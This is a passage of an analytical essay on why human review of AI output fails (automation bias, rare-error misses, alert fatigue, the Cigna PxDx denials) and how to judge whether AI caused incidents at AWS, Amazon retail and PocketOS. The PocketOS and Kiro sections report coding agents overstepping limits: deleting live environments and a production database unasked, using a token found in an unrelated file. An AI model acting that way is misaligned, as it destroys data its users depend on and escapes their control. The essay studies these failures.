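Researchers call it an error of omission when a reviewer misses something the machine didn't flag, and an error of commission when a reviewer follows its bad advice. Most later studies measure errors of commission, which are easier to set up in an experiment. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5%.

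Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% and the others scored 84.9%, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output.

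Both studies compare bad advice with good advice, so part of each gap comes from the help that good advice gives. A comparison with no advice would isolate the harm done by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

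Effects were much smaller in other experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

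That 7% is hard to compare with the radiologists' results, because its denominator includes images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, for example, 7% of all estimates would be 28% of the estimates made with wrong advice. A low rate of automation bias may therefore mean only that the AI made few mistakes.

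The pathologists did half their estimates under time pressure, which makes the study unusually relevant to overload. They did not switch from right to wrong more often when they had to hurry, but their errors in these cases were larger, and they moved further towards the AI's estimates in general. Rosbach and colleagues model the final estimate as a weighted average of the person's own and the AI's:

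final = (1 − w) × own + w × AI

The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Partial trust like this can still lead to the wrong decision. For example, a common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable. If an expert who would have correctly estimated 20% sees an AI estimate of 34% and gives it a weight of 0.45, the expert will say about 26%. The laboratory would then run the test on a sample that is unfit for it.

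People also err by rejecting correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the general public responded to AI advice. Incorrect advice misled 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it did not measure what people overlook when the AI gives no advice. Training or selection may explain the cadets' lower rate, though neither helped the doctors in Qazi's study enough.

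Real clinics may differ from experiments too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had help from the chatbot with those of doctors who did not. The researchers could not tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The trial did not plant errors, however, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught any. Research summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one in several kinds of diagnosis. That finding is compatible with automation bias, because if the advice is usually right, following it too readily improves the average while making the machine's mistakes harder to stop.

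The size of the bias depends on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Workload also matters. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who treat over-reliance as a problem of allocating attention. People with several demands on them take attention away from whatever seems to need it least, such as a machine with a good record. Overload therefore leaves less time for review and also lowers k, because the reviewer is less critical in the time that remains.

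### Watching for something that rarely happens

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. One of these is watching the automatic system in case it fails, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

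She also noticed that companies often install a computer because it makes decisions faster, or using more information, than a person can. A person who has to check those decisions can't repeat them in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, so errors that look acceptable get through. The operator also loses the practice needed to take over, which makes rare failures harder to handle.

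Rarity itself makes errors easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered, computer-generated images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After a long run of images without a tool, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one.

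Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Later work by Wolfe's group found that the correction option did not restore performance in harder searches that looked more like real baggage. Evidence from a hospital is more convincing. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

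Both studies tested visual search by people who weren't relying on AI, and reading code or an insurance claim is a different task. If the effect carries over even partly, it weakens the common reassurance that human review gets easier as AI gets better. Reviewers of a better system find fewer errors, so they have less reason to expect one in the next item.

A more accurate machine still helps if the volume stays the same. At Wolfe's miss rates, reviewers checking 1,000 items miss 16 of 100 errors when 10% of items contain errors, and three of ten when 1% do. If an organisation responds to the improvement by processing ten times as many items, reviewers miss 30 of 100 errors, nearly twice as many as before the machine improved. This assumes that reviewers also have ten times as many hours for checking, and the result is worse if they have fewer.

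### The hundredth approval

Many AI tools repeatedly ask for permission. A coding agent may ask before it runs a command, opens a file or connects to a website, and most of its requests are harmless. People who have approved many of these requests tend to approve the next one without reading it. Doctors have a similar problem, called alert fatigue, with hospital software that interrupts them with warnings about drug interactions and overdue tests.

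Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the software records of 112 primary-care clinicians in the United States. The likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder received during a patient's visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The researchers found no evidence that workload itself made a difference, or that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert over the following months.

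These results suggest that repeating reminders that add no new information does more harm than tiredness. A clinician who has already dismissed a reminder about a patient has good reason to dismiss it again, but then gets into the habit of dismissing reminders that deserve attention. The study observed ordinary practice, so it can't rule out that patients who trigger many reminders are also those for whom reminders are often wrong.

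Experiments on computer security show more directly that people get used to warnings. Vance and colleagues (2018) had people install phone apps over three weeks and showed them a warning about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower when the warnings changed appearance. People had probably stopped seeing a familiar box as something to read, because a new colour or layout should not have helped much if they were merely tired.

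Requests to approve an AI agent's actions are harder to judge than warnings, because the reviewer has to work out what the agent is doing and why, while a person who ignores a warning at least knows what they were doing themselves. A company that runs many agents at once has many more of these requests to review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

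### Text that reads well

Language models almost always write fluently, even when what they write is false. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. They seem to take ease of reading as a sign of truth, even when it depends only on the colour of the text.

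Clumsy wording used to give reviewers a reason to look closer, because errors of fact in ordinary human work often come with other signs of haste. Reviewers have lost that clue with AI systems, which can produce a false reference with the right punctuation, a plausible title and the names of real researchers in the field. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up.

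The link between fluency and automation bias is still mostly an inference. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. However, Naito cites two experiments in which people rated a text as less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated, regardless of whether it was true or who wrote it. Reviewers of AI output usually know where it came from, so their suspicion may offset some of the effect of fluent prose. It doesn't help them find errors, because general suspicion applies equally to the true sentences.

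Having the AI explain its answers often fails to make review more reliable. In a randomised study described in *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians recommendations from a deliberately biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and adding visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. For example, a highlighted line in a contract shows the reviewer what to check, but a paragraph on why the contract is safe can persuade the reviewer without making the contract easier to check.

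### The Cigna denials

The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 on how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reviewed claims. Cigna's software, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis on the claim. If the diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list for that procedure, the software marks the claim for denial as medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor must review such a denial before the insurer issues it.

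Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one recalled that "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

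Cigna designed the system this way because it lacked the capacity for manual review. An ordinary denial required review by a nurse and a doctor, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the bills in question were no larger than that, so Cigna had paid them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. He also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials, and that the software only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

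Cigna calls the reporting inaccurate. The company says that it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94% of the claims in question are paid automatically, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also says that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Cigna says the software matches codes and uses neither algorithms nor artificial intelligence. Cigna (2025) again denied in a court filing that PxDx is an algorithm.

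Much of this reply fits the reported figures. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that the software did not pay, it would have processed about five million claims in those two months, which is possible for an insurer with 18 million customers. The dispute over the word "algorithm" makes little difference here, because a simple rule and a language model can both be wrong about a patient, and the doctor who signs is supposed to catch the error.

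Cigna's better argument is that its doctors did review the claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document setting out both sides' positions, the company says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another figure.

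A doctor could innocently average 1.2 seconds per claim by taking a minute to decide that a diagnosis doesn't justify a certain test, then applying that decision to fifty identical claims. The doctor might have properly reviewed the rule, but would not have reviewed the fifty patients' cases. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose story opens the ProPublica article, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the blood test, which confirmed the deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who read his medical record found that the test had been necessary.

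According to the former employees, the first reviewer never saw the patient's record, which contained the facts that justified the test. More time would not have helped without it. On the reported facts, the PxDx sign-off was nominal review in the sense used here, since it put a doctor's name on each denial with little chance of catching a wrong one, whether the average was 1.2 seconds or ten.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to go ahead. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not read this requirement as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that if, as the patients allege,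 doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each request, they can't even provide oversight.

At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the allegations in the complaint are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors worked that way. The judge dismissed the patients' legal claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had not had insurance claims denied through PxDx.

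Two patients remained as plaintiffs by August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on the timetable. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed that the patients file their arguments for a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position by 29 October 2026, and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Until a court rules on the facts in one of these cases, the 1.2-second figure rests on documents that journalists saw and that Cigna disputes.

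### Telling real review from nominal review

The time a reviewer spends on each item is the easiest thing to measure, but it is better for detecting nominal review than for confirming real review. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so someone who approves a 1,000-word report after ten seconds has not read it. Someone who approves it after ten minutes may have read it or may have been doing something else. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends an hour on one claim and a second on each of the other 59 averages about a minute per claim, the same as one who spends a minute on every claim. Once managers set a minimum time, reviewers will learn to keep items open without reading them.

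Managers may also look at how often reviewers reject items. A reviewer who has rejected none of 10,000 items is probably not checking, unless the items are extremely good. Less extreme rates are hard to interpret because they depend on both the reviewer and the machine. A 1% rejection rate could mean that 1% of items contain errors and the reviewer catches them all, or that 4% do and the reviewer catches a quarter. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, since the cadets and members of the public who rejected correct advice would have looked diligent by this measure.

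Written comments are becoming weaker evidence that a person has thought about the work, because an overloaded reviewer can have AI write them. Naito cites an estimate that AI generated the whole text of 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Some of these reviews may have been good, but their length and detail are no evidence that a human read the paper.

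Appeals reveal errors that the review missed, but only when somebody complains. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about how often appeals against PxDx denials succeeded. She took the success rate to mean that patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate probably exaggerates the share of denials that were wrong. But if few people appeal, the number of successful appeals greatly understates the number of wrong denials. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal, according to one of its internal documents.

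An organisation can measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting some in the normal flow of work. It counts how many the reviewers catch and removes the rest before they take effect. Airport scanners do this by adding images of weapons to pictures of real luggage, and Evans and colleagues did it with mammograms. Because the organisation knows how many errors it planted, it can separate the reviewers' performance from the machine's, which it can't do with a rejection rate.

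This test can overstate how well reviewers catch errors if the planted errors are too easy. People tend to invent the kinds of errors they already know about, while the dangerous ones may be subtle faults like the missing limit in Grafana's query. Frequent planting also makes errors more common, so reviewers become more alert than usual during the test. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding their cases over nine months, but adding cases slowly means waiting longer for a precise estimate. For example, a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

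## What it means to say that AI caused a failure

People who agree on everything that happened in a failure can still disagree about whether AI caused it. Some mean that the failure would not have happened without the AI. Others mean that the AI did something a person or an ordinary program would not have done, or that the AI is what needs to be fixed. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

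### Three tests of the claim

The removal test is whether the failure would have happened without the AI's action. The substitution test is whether another tool or person with the same permissions would have done the same. The prevention test identifies the change that would best prevent a repeat.

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the only copy of the shop's orders. By the removal test, the agent caused the loss, since the orders would still exist if it had left them alone. If the folder was labelled "temporary files, safe to delete", most people would have deleted it too, so the substitution test suggests the label was the problem. If it was labelled "current orders", a person would probably have left it alone, and the agent's behaviour explains the loss much better. In both cases, the best way to prevent a repeat may be to keep a second copy of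 the orders, which would also protect against a careless employee or a broken disk.

The removal test counts too many things as causes to settle an argument. The shop's request and the lack of a second copy were as necessary to the loss as the agent's action. The test can also miss an obvious cause. If the disk was going to fail an hour later, the shop would have lost its orders even without the agent's deletion, so the test would not count the deletion as a cause. Porter and colleagues' broader test handles that case better, because the deletion completed a set of conditions sufficient for the loss before the disk could fail.

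The result of the substitution test depends on the substitute. A cautious engineer and a tired one might treat the same folder differently, and a script that only copies files would never delete it. The prevention test depends on who can make the change. The shop can copy its orders today, but only the agent's developer can retrain the agent. The best remedy may also have little to do with fault. For example, sprinklers may be the best protection against arson even though the arsonist causes the fire.

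In the shop, the deletion is the proximate cause, the last action that led directly to the failure. The decision to keep only one copy is an organisational cause, a decision about matters such as staffing, permissions, data or procedure that made the failure possible or likely. Much of the public argument about AI failures is between people who each describe one of these causes and deny the other.

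### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

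Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. One senior employee described this outage and an earlier one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon publicly replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer's role, the set of permissions attached to an account, was wrong. Amazon said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the involvement of AI was a "coincidence". Amazon didn't mention or deny the deletion in its public reply.

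The two sides also disagree about where in Amazon the earlier outage happened. Employees linked it to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

If the Financial Times's account is right, Kiro was a cause of the interruption under the removal test, because Cost Explorer would have kept running if Kiro hadn't deleted the environment. The broad role and the missing approval were causes by the same test. The substitution test is harder to apply. Engineers often rebuild cloud environments from scratch, and an engineer who believed this one was safe to rebuild could have caused the same interruption. Another might have checked whether customers were using it, or repaired the fault in place. Amazon's review of the incident is internal, so outsiders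 can't see what the engineers asked Kiro to do or what information it had.

Amazon responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live system that customers use. A second reviewer can stop a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposes it, which supports Amazon's view that the problem was not specific to AI. But the label "user error" does not fit well with a remedy that included a new company rule. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* similarly points out that the safeguards came only after the incident. If AWS could have required peer review in November, the lack of it was an organisational cause.

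Mandatory review also requires reviewers to have time for it, and Amazon may have been reducing that time. Rosner-Uddin reports that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

### Amazon's argument, premise by premise

Amazon's case that AI was not the cause can be set out in four steps, though the company leaves the third unsaid:

1. The engineer's role allowed an action that it should not have allowed.
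2. Any other developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption with that role.
3. If something else could have caused the same failure, the tool that was actually involved is not the cause.
4. A person's mistake made the role too broad.

Therefore the cause was user error and not AI.

Nobody disputes the first premise, and the second is plausible. The fourth is probably true but vague, because Amazon does not say who made the mistake. Engineers at large companies don't usually set their own permissions. If an administrator set up the role, the "user" who made the error may not have been the person using Kiro.

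The third premise is the weak one, because it treats "could have" as if it meant "would have". Any driver could crash on an icy bend, but that doesn't mean drink played no part when a drunk driver does. A tool's behaviour affects how likely a bad permission is to do harm. If n is the number of tasks, p the share of them that run with too broad a role, and q the chance that such a task ends with the deletion of something live, the expected number of deletions is

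F = n × p × q

If 1% of 100,000 tasks have a bad role, and an agent deletes something live in one of every 1,000 of those tasks, the expected number of deletions is one. If people doing the same tasks by hand would delete something live in only one of every 10,000, the expected number is 0.1. So a person would not have made at least nine in ten of the agent's deletions, even though each one also required a bad role.

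These figures are invented, but they show why "user error, not AI" is a false choice. Amazon could prevent 90% of the deletions either by correcting 90% of the bad roles or by making the agent as careful as a person. We can't use the formula to divide the blame between the role and the agent, because setting either p or q to zero prevents every deletion.

Amazon's better version of the argument, reported by Rosner-Uddin, is that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If the agent's q is no higher than a person's, the choice of tool made little difference and the role deserves most of the attention. But Amazon published no figures, and it can only make the comparison if it records which tasks AI carried out. Even if q is equal, agents that perform ten times as many tasks as people will cause ten times as many deletions.

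The word "coincidence" is also partly justified. At a company where most developers use AI every week, AI will have been used at some point in the work leading up to most failures, including many it did not contribute to. Two incidents are too few to show a higher failure rate. But "coincidence" is still a strange word for an incident in which, according to the published account, the AI tool did the deleting.

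Amazon explained a much larger AWS outage in December 2021 differently. The company said the outage began with an automated program meant to make its network more reliable, according to Fortune (2021). People wrote that program, so Amazon could have blamed human error then too. The explanations may differ because an engineer was using Kiro, whereas the 2021 program ran automatically.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

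In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, which led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors. An internal review named the AI tool Q as "one of the primary contributors", according to Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*. On 5 March, the website and app went down for nearly six hours. NDTV, citing Business Insider, puts the loss at 6.3 million orders and reports that somebody had deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

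A briefing note for an Amazon meeting about the outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the note's list of contributing factors, which included new uses of generative AI that lacked established safeguards. Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Two Fortune articles report the deletion but credit different outlets. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, credits the Financial Times, which she says saw both versions, and Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits CNBC.

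The deletion could have been a correction, although it looks bad. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. If so, a draft that linked the whole series to AI was wrong. However, Roytburg says the draft covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement is about outages in a single week. AI could have been a minor factor that week and a larger one over the preceding months. Amazon has not published a count of incidents involving AI for the longer period.

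In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. The first claim is hard to accept, because if the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the AI was a cause by the removal test.

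The substitution test gives Amazon more support. An engineer who read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake. But a wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and a summary may leave that out. The word "inferred" also suggests that the tool went beyond what the page said. For prevention, the obvious steps are to correct the wiki and limit how far one engineer's mistake can spread. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

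AI can contribute to a failure by writing code, giving advice or acting on a system directly, and the statement about AI-written code covers only the first. An AI tool gave the retail engineer advice, and Kiro acted directly, so "no AI-written code" could be true of both incidents. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) says the best objection to his own warnings is that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code, and he notes that Microsoft denied AI caused its November outage. He concedes too much, because Grafana's AI-generated query broke a live database, though on a far smaller scale.

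Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about what changed afterwards. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the systems that matter most to customers, under which engineers must document each change, get two people to review it and pass automated checks.

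These reports conflict less than they appear to. A rule that covers every change to an important system is not specific to AI, even if AI-assisted changes helped to prompt it. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a more specific denial, that engineers do not need senior approval for every AI-assisted change, which is consistent with stricter approval for some. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary on the outages, repeats the senior-review rule as fact.

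Whatever its scope, the reset fits the evidence about prevention, which points to gaps in approval that banning AI tools would not have fixed. The 5 March outage led to about fifty times as many lost orders as the one on 2 March, and the reports attribute it to a skipped approval process and do not mention AI. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an excerpt of Business Insider's reporting, adds that in some of the failures the requirement for two people to authorise a change was missing or had been bypassed.

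### Nine seconds at PocketOS

AI's part is clearer in a failure at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

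During a routine task in the staging environment, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to solve this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it used a token, a code that authorises a program to give Railway instructions, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account, including the live database. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, and the next morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

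Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules. He also blames Railway for storing backups in the same volume as the data, allowing deletion with a single command, and issuing tokens whose permissions customers could not limit. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". None of the tokens he lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so Crane's complaint about tokens partly stands.

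Railway also admits that its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the older route that the agent used deleted the volume at once. It has since added the delay there too. Leib (2026) of ABC News reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed Railway had recovered the database. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but his company wrote in its blog post that the agent found the token on the user's machine. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib reports no reply from either.

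Crane's most striking evidence is what he calls the agent's confession. Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had violated every principle it was given. A language model can explain an action convincingly even when the explanation doesn't match the process that led to the action. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. The command that deleted the volume is much better evidence, and Railway and Crane both quote it.

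Under the removal test, the agent, the powerful token and Railway's immediate compliance all caused the deletion. Under the substitution test, the case against the agent is stronger than in the Cost Explorer incident. An ordinary script for managing domains would never have searched for a token and deleted a database with it. A person might have confused staging with production, but few engineers with a login problem would take a token from an unrelated file and delete a volume without checking what was on it. The agent chose deletion as a way of doing something else, and nobody had asked for it.

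Under the prevention test, most of the responsibility still falls on Railway. A 48-hour delay on deletions would protect every customer from a mistake by any agent, script or person, and Railway could add it within days. PocketOS could also have kept a recent backup with another company. A more careful model would help, but PocketOS's written rules against destructive actions did not stop its agent. Crane himself concludes that the systems receiving an agent's commands have to do the enforcing. So even for PocketOS, the company with the strongest grounds for blaming AI, the remedies are mostly about permissions and backups.

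### Who gains from each explanation

Amazon had several interests in the Cost Explorer dispute. It employs the engineers, runs the service, and sells AI agents to other companies. GeekWire notes that those sales made the story particularly unwelcome. Blaming "user error" protects them at the expense of the engineers' reputations. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that the company usually owns up to its outages well, but published two rebuttals within three weeks once reporters linked outages to AI. Quinn advises companies on reducing their AWS bills and writes a sarcastic newsletter about Amazon, so the story suits him. His contrast is still fair, though inaccurate coverage would also give Amazon a reason to respond.

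Blaming an individual's mistake is usually cheapest for employers, because they can respond with training and without changing staffing. Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, which the company disputes. Blaming AI can also suit managers if they would otherwise have to admit that they cut too many people. Employees who distrust AI tools or see them as a threat to their jobs have their own reasons to blame AI. Most of the employees quoted about Amazon were anonymous.

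Suppliers tend to attribute failures to the part of the system that someone else sells. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" draws attention away from Railway's own deletion route, and within days he was promoting a Railway product called Guardrails. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for the database software company Prisma as part of a series about its new product, calls such deletions "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Crane, who had angry customers and had contacted lawyers, had reason to stress his suppliers' faults over his own decision to rely on backups he had not checked.

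Journalists gain readers from stories about AI out of control, and headlines often go further than the reporting. In the headline of Rosner-Uddin's article, a bot takes down Amazon Web Services, but the article describes an interruption to a single tool in part of China. Harvey (2026) is titled *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*, although the briefing note referred only to AI-assisted changes.

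Disputed claims that AI caused a failure can stay on record after news coverage ends. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the March outages to poorly reviewed AI-generated code, and the summary omits Amazon's denial. Another entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, mentions Amazon's explanation of the Kiro incident but classifies the event as a "malfunction" of the AI. Researchers who count entries like these will treat disputed explanations as settled.

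An interested party can still be right, so motives are mainly a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting that party. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight. Railway gained little by conceding that its token setup was confusing. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose course website lost its live database when he used Anthropic's Claude Code, could easily have blamed the agent, but he told Nolan that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. He had made a small setup error on a new laptop and then let the agent make changes without the usual checks.

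### Whether to name the AI

The best reason to leave AI out of the explanation is to focus on permissions, backups and approvals, which a deployer, the organisation using the AI, can change at once and which also protect against failures caused by people and ordinary software. A company that blames the agent may replace it and leave the dangerous token in place. Blaming AI also gives people an excuse, which is why CloudNativePG refuses to accept "The AI generated it" from contributors. As AI becomes part of nearly all software work, saying that it was involved will explain less about why something broke.

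Naming AI as a cause is useful for an equally practical reason. An agent can turn a permission that was harmless when people used it carefully into a frequent source of damage, and nobody will notice if every case is recorded as user error. Testing Amazon's claim that mistakes are no more common with AI requires records that identify the AI's part. Some remedies also have to come from the companies that make agents. Cursor can block destructive commands more reliably, and Anthropic can train its models to stop and ask, but neither has much reason to do so if its customers accept all the blame.

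Most of the objections to calling AI *the* cause of a failure don't apply to calling it *a* cause. The person who set up the role isn't excused, and the organisation is still responsible for its missing safeguards. An accurate one-sentence explanation of the Cost Explorer failure would be that Kiro deleted a live environment, using permissions that were too broad, without a second person's approval. Whether Kiro was more likely than an engineer to do that is a separate question, which the public evidence doesn't answer. In the PocketOS case, the AI was very probably more likely than an engineer to do what it did.

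## The Minab school strike and its changing explanations

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The US military had used AI to help plan its strikes, and within days journalists and politicians were asking whether a language model had chosen the school. Later reports blamed human analysts, then commanders who ignored warnings, and then a combination of old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by late November. Amazon and the founder of PocketOS published their own accounts of their incidents, but almost everything known about the causes of the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials.

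### What is known about the strike

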